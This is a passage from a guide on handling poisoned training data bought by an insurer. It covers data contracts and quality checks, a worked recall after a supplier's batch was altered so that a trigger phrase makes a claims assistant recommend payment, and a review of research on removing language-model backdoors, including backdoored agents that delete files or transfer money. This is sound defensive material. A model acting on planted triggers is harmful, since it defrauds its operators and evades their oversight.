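Bitol's *Service-Level Agreement (SLA)* recommends a vocabulary that includes the time to detect an issue, to notify and to repair, and it allows users to add their own terms. It doesn't define when the 24 hours begin, so the legal contract has to specify that.

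Software can also check the data against rules in the file. Bitol's *Data Quality* describes built-in checks for row counts and for empty, missing, invalid and duplicate values. Suppose a monthly delivery includes the tenant's claim about the leaking ceiling, and a dishonest labeller has changed the reply from "ask for photographs" to "pay".

| Term | Can software check it? | Result for the planted example |
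|---|---|---|
| The delivery contains 5,000 examples | Yes | Passes, as one of the 5,000 |
| Every reply has a labeller's code | Yes | Passes, with code 48 |
| The decision is one of four allowed answers | Yes | Passes, because "pay" is allowed |
| The newest example is less than 30 days old | Yes, with some tools | Passes |
| A reports incidents within 24 hours | Not from the data; someone has to record both times | Not a check on examples |

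These checks concern the data's form and age, which an attacker has no reason to get wrong. They are still worth running because they take little effort and catch broken files. The standard also accepts custom database queries, which can check more than form and age. One query could confirm that no labeller's code appears on more than 50 replies. Another could count how often a suspicious phrase appears with a decision to pay, but only after someone has identified the phrase.

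A run can also succeed when the software has checked very little. The open-source tool Data Contract CLI tests only two service levels, freshness and retention, according to its *Define your Service Levels*. It skips all others without failing the run, including latency, the term that Bitol prefers to freshness. A file that follows Bitol's advice could therefore pass without any test of the data's age. Another tool, DQX, reads only latency, and its documentation notes that one of its functions can't yet turn latency into a check.

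Retention is a worse problem for a buyer who wants evidence. The contract requires A to keep its change logs for years, but Data Contract CLI checks that a supplier has deleted old data. If the insurer entered a retention period of five years, the check would fail if A kept a log for six years and pass if A had deleted everything except last week's entries. An engineer should therefore test each rule with a file that ought to fail before relying on the rule.

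### The first day of a recall

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep an incident response plan for their AI supply chain but does not specify the steps. The most important step for training data is recalling a dataset, which means withdrawing it from use and finding every model trained on it.

Suppose that at nine o'clock on a Tuesday in February 2027, A reports tampering with batch 1. In June 2025 somebody used an engineer's login to change replies to claims that contained a certain odd phrase, so that they recommended payment. A doesn't yet know how many. The change came before A signed the file, so every signature and hash that the insurer checked was valid. The insurer could aim for these times:

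| Time since A's notice | Action | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Suspend batch 1 in the catalogue and stop any training job that has already loaded it | A's notice with the file's hash; catalogue entry |
| 2 hours | Preserve evidence | Sealed delivery and manifest; training and catalogue logs; model files, code and settings |
| 4 hours | Find every affected dataset and model | Training log with hashes; links from each model to its starting model and from each variant to its original |
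| 6 hours | Limit what those models may do | List of where each model runs and who can switch it off |
| 2 days | Test for the reported behaviour and search past claims | A's description of the change; test claims; log of replies, model versions and payments |
| 3 days | Notify the people affected | Results of the search; contracts and insurance policies with their notice periods |
| 10 days | Choose between removing the behaviour and retraining | Test results; A's list of changed examples; cost and delay of each option |

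An engineer trying to help may delete batch 1 and overwrite the old assistant with a retrained one within the hour. That would destroy the insurer's best evidence that A's examples caused its losses, so the insurer needs to save the files before any repair. It also needs to turn off automatic deletion, because logs are often erased after a fixed period and the oldest entries may be the most useful.

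According to the training log, batch 1 went into two models, the claims assistant and the pilot that never entered service. The recall should also cover a third model, for motor claims, because engineers built it by fine-tuning the assistant. The insurer has also written its own variants of batch 1, and the phrase may have survived in them, so the variants' catalogue entry needs to be suspended too.

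The order in the table suits an assistant whose replies are all checked by a handler. If the assistant could pay claims on its own, the insurer should switch off that ability in the first 15 minutes and look for other models afterwards. If handlers check every reply, the assistant can keep running for most claims. Any claim containing the phrase goes to a handler without the assistant's draft, so that a confident recommendation to pay doesn't influence the decision. Only the few people who set up this rule should know the phrase, because anyone who learns it could use it.

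### Testing the models and telling people

The insurer's handlers pick 100 old claims that nobody should pay without seeing photographs. The insurer gives all three models three versions of each claim: unchanged, with the phrase added, and with a similar phrase added. It also gives the same 300 inputs to the trial model that it trained during acceptance testing without A's data. If the assistant recommends payment in 85 claims with the phrase and 2 without it, and the trial model hardly ever does, A's report is probably right.

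A clean result would be less conclusive. No payments in 100 claims would suggest that the phrase works less than 3 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. But A may have described the phrase wrongly, or found only one of two changes the intruder made. The three models should stay restricted until A finishes its own investigation.

Meanwhile an engineer searches the log of past claims. Suppose 14 claims since the launch contained the phrase, and handlers approved payment on 11 of them. A human investigator should look at all 14. Some policyholders may have used the phrase by chance, so the phrase alone doesn't prove fraud.

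The insurer needs to tell the claims handlers first, because they have been approving the assistant's drafts. It also needs to tell the motor team, although that team has never dealt with A. The insurer's lawyers check whether any regulator requires a notice and by when, and whoever manages the company's own insurance checks its policies for the same requirements. If an honest customer's claim needs a new decision, the insurer should tell that customer what has changed. The insurer should also ask A whether the intruder reached data for other buyers, who may be using the same poisoned examples.

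### A missing record makes the recall larger

A compares batch 1 with the freelancers' original submissions and finds 120 changed replies. The insurer has eight models besides its trial models, and it uses its training log to trace three of them to the batch. The recall would be larger if either company had kept worse records.

| What is missing | Suspect examples | Suspect models |
|---|---|---|
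| Nothing | 120 | 3 |
| A's original submissions | 38,000 | 3 |
| The insurer's links between datasets and models | 120 | 8 |
| Both | 38,000 | 8 |

If testing one model and searching its past replies takes two working days, the missing links increase the work from 6 days for three models to 16 days for eight. The five extra models may be clean, but their users face the same restrictions in the meantime.

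The insurer can rule out some models by date. A model whose training ended before A's delivery arrived can't have learned from it, unless engineers have since trained it further. Tests are less useful for ruling models out, because a model that doesn't react to the phrase may still have trained on the file. A model that does react almost certainly belongs in the recall.

A gap can also make a recall too small, which is more dangerous. If nobody recorded that the motor model started from the assistant, a search for batch 1 would find two models and look complete. The insurer should therefore treat an unrecorded starting model as a possible link to A until someone shows otherwise.

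### Whether further training removes a backdoor

The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* made many researchers pessimistic about removing backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises its findings that some planted behaviours survived ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed and depend heavily on what the defender knows.

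The insurer is in the easiest position because it knows the phrase. It can use unlearning, which here means training the model on claims that contain the phrase and have the right replies. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, did something similar with six models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. These switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, the researchers continued training on ordinary web text and inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1 per cent of the samples, leaving the text after it unchanged. Twenty rounds of adjustment were largely enough to suppress the targeted backdoor.

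Removing one backdoor often weakened others that the researchers hadn't targeted. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the switch to German also suppressed the switch to French, and so did unlearning either change of case. But the fixed-sentence backdoors kept working almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues compared the changes inside the models and found that removal carried over when two backdoors needed similar changes. A defender who doesn't know what else an attacker planted can't tell in advance whether removing one backdoor will weaken the others.

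They also ran a control with the same amount of text, about 84 million tokens, but no triggers, and the backdoors still worked. Souly and colleagues found that long training on clean data weakened a backdoor, so the control may have been too short.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A supplier may have found only part of what the intruder did. Huang and colleagues tested an indirect defence against a backdoor the defender doesn't know about. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the first backdoor. The researchers ran 115 experiments on AI agents built from one 8-billion-parameter model. The agents' original backdoors made them delete files, transfer money or send data to outsiders.

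Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56 per cent of cases. In the others, the first backdoor survived in some form, and sometimes the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted action. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. The researchers scored 40 runs in detail, and in 35 of them the original attack's success rate ended below 5 per cent. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, no original backdoor survived the first step intact, but a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't deliberately choose one of the same type.

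Attackers can also plant several backdoors in one model. With up to four, the first step erased only about 36 per cent of them. The researchers then tried a case closer to the insurer's, in which the defender knows one of the original triggers and unlearns it directly. This brought 52 of the 60 other backdoors below 5 per cent. That is encouraging, but unlearning the reported phrase might well leave a second one in place if somebody had planted one in batch 1.

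These models may not return to their original state even when they behave properly. One version of the unlearning taught the agent to say that it had seen the defender's trigger and then decline to act. All three models that the researchers checked this way still recognised the trigger every time. The researchers also found traces of the attacker's original trigger inside a repaired model, although its answers were normal. The study covers one model and one set of test tasks, so its percentages may not hold for a claims assistant.

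*BackFlush* (2026) reports that adding and then removing auxiliary data also eliminated existing backdoors in its tests, but one of its two variants made the model less useful. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows that someone who releases a model can design its backdoor to survive clean fine-tuning without knowing in advance what that fine-tuning will be. Training methods that help a model keep its old skills made the backdoor more persistent. This risk concerns the insurer's base model more than A's data. A clean-up file needs the same approval as any other training data, since *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes attacks that plant a backdoor during unlearning.

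### Judging a repair

A repair can fail by leaving the backdoor in place or by damaging the model. The TrojAI programme combined both in one score, which Reese and colleagues call fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (ordinary score after ÷ ordinary score before)

For language models, the ordinary score comes from a general-knowledge exam, but the insurer could use its own test claims instead. If a repair cuts the phrase's success from 95 to 5 per cent and the assistant's accuracy falls from 80 to 76 per cent, fidelity is about 0.90. Despite this high score, the phrase still works on one claim in 20, a rate at which Huang and colleagues would count the backdoor as erased. The insurer should set its own limit for attack success and consider the two parts of the fidelity score separately.

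Repairs can also harm clean models. In a test on models that classify street signs, a simple method that removes suspicious parts of the network left the attack working 24 per cent of the time. Clean models given the same treatment were right only 51 per cent of the time. Other methods in the programme did much better. Still, a recall that covers eight models because of missing records would expose five clean ones to this risk.

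### Returning to an earlier model, or retraining

None of these removal studies tested a return to an earlier model, but a version saved before the bad data arrived can't have learned from it. This approach depends on accurate training logs, and it doesn't remove poison that came earlier, for example in the base model. The insurer's first assistant was already trained on batch 1, so the only earlier version is the base model, which hasn't been trained to handle claims. The insurer could prepare for the next recall by training and approving a spare assistant without A's data. The spare would be worse at household claims, but handlers could use it within an hour.

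For this recall, the insurer should retrain the assistant from the base model. The fine-tuning is small compared with the base model's pretraining, and starting again removes anything the assistant learned from batch 1, including changes that A hasn't found. Unlearning would make more sense if the fault were in the base model, which the insurer can't retrain, or if the insurer needed a temporary repair while waiting for new data.

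The insurer then has to decide which examples to keep. The assistant's training set had 78,000 examples, 38,000 of them from batch 1. If A stored the freelancers' original submissions where the stolen login couldn't reach them, its list of 120 changes is credible, and the insurer can train on the other 77,880 examples after a new test and approval. If the intruder could have edited the originals too, comparing the batch with them proves little, and the insurer should drop all of batch 1 and train on the remaining 40,000 examples until A replaces the batch.

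The new assistant goes through the same 300 test inputs as the old one, and through other phrases from the list the engineers made during acceptance testing. The old model stays sealed as evidence. The motor model has to be rebuilt on top of the new assistant, because replacing the assistant doesn't change the copy the motor team is already using.
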